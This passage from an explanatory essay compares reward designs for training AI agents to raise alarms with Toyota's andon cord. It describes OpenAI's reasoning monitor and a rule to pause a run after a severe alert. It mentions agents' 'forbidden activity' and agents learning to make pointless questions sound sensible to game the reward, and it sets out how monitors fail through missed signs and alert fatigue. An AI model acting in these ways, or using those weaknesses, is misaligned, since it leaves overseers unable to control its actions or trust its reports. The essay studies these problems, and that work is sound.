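None of these rewards gives a false alarm as high a score as a good catch, and the one in Liang and colleagues' experiment scores it below a wrong answer. The others mainly reward justified alarms and keep the penalty for unnecessary ones small, or at least in proportion. This balance also sets the threshold for raising an alarm, so a small deduction such as Trinh and colleagues' can leave an agent quite willing to ask.

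A team leader can thank a worker for a false alarm without leading her to pull the cord all day, because she also has a car to finish, teammates to face and some pride in her judgement. An agent in training has only its score, so if every question raised that score, even a false alarm, the agent would ask without end.

A developer could approximate the team leader's thanks by scoring a question on what the agent knew when it asked. The model that estimated users' burden for Zhang and colleagues worked this way, since it was not given the reply. A sensible question about a bolt with a 30% chance of being bad would then get the same score whether the bolt was loose or sound, so a sensible false alarm would not be penalized. The agent might learn to make pointless questions sound sensible, and somebody would have to check for that.

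Thanking workers who raise alarms can also help revive the habit in silent workers nearby, who hear the thanks too. The rewards in training can't do this because they apply only to alarms the agent itself raises, so an agent that has been silent for a long time would probably need worked examples to imitate first, like those Liang and colleagues used.

### Stopping unless someone objects

In response to the July incident, OpenAI also set a rule for the people who receive alerts from its monitoring software. The software reads agents' written reasoning and alerts researchers and security staff if an agent does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, they should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

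Toyota's line works in a similar way. After a worker pulls the cord, the line stops at the fixed position unless the worker or the team leader cancels the call in time. Nobody has to prove that the problem is real first, and if they are still unsure when time runs out, the line stops. This protects people who raise false alarms without rewarding them for it, because an unexplained alert is enough reason to pause.

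The software raises the alarm, so the rule doesn't depend on the agent's willingness to speak. It would still work if training had stopped the agent from reporting anything, as long as the agent's reasoning or actions revealed the problem. An agent that never noticed the contradiction about administrators would probably not trigger the alarm.

The software depends on the staff who respond to its alerts. OpenAI admits that one of its teams noticed some of the agents' forbidden activity in late May and that some early signs should have brought a response sooner. It has since written clearer rules about when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. If the software raises too many false alerts, the staff will have trouble taking each one seriously, as nurses surrounded by monitors do, and may come to think 30 minutes is plenty of time to dismiss a new alert.
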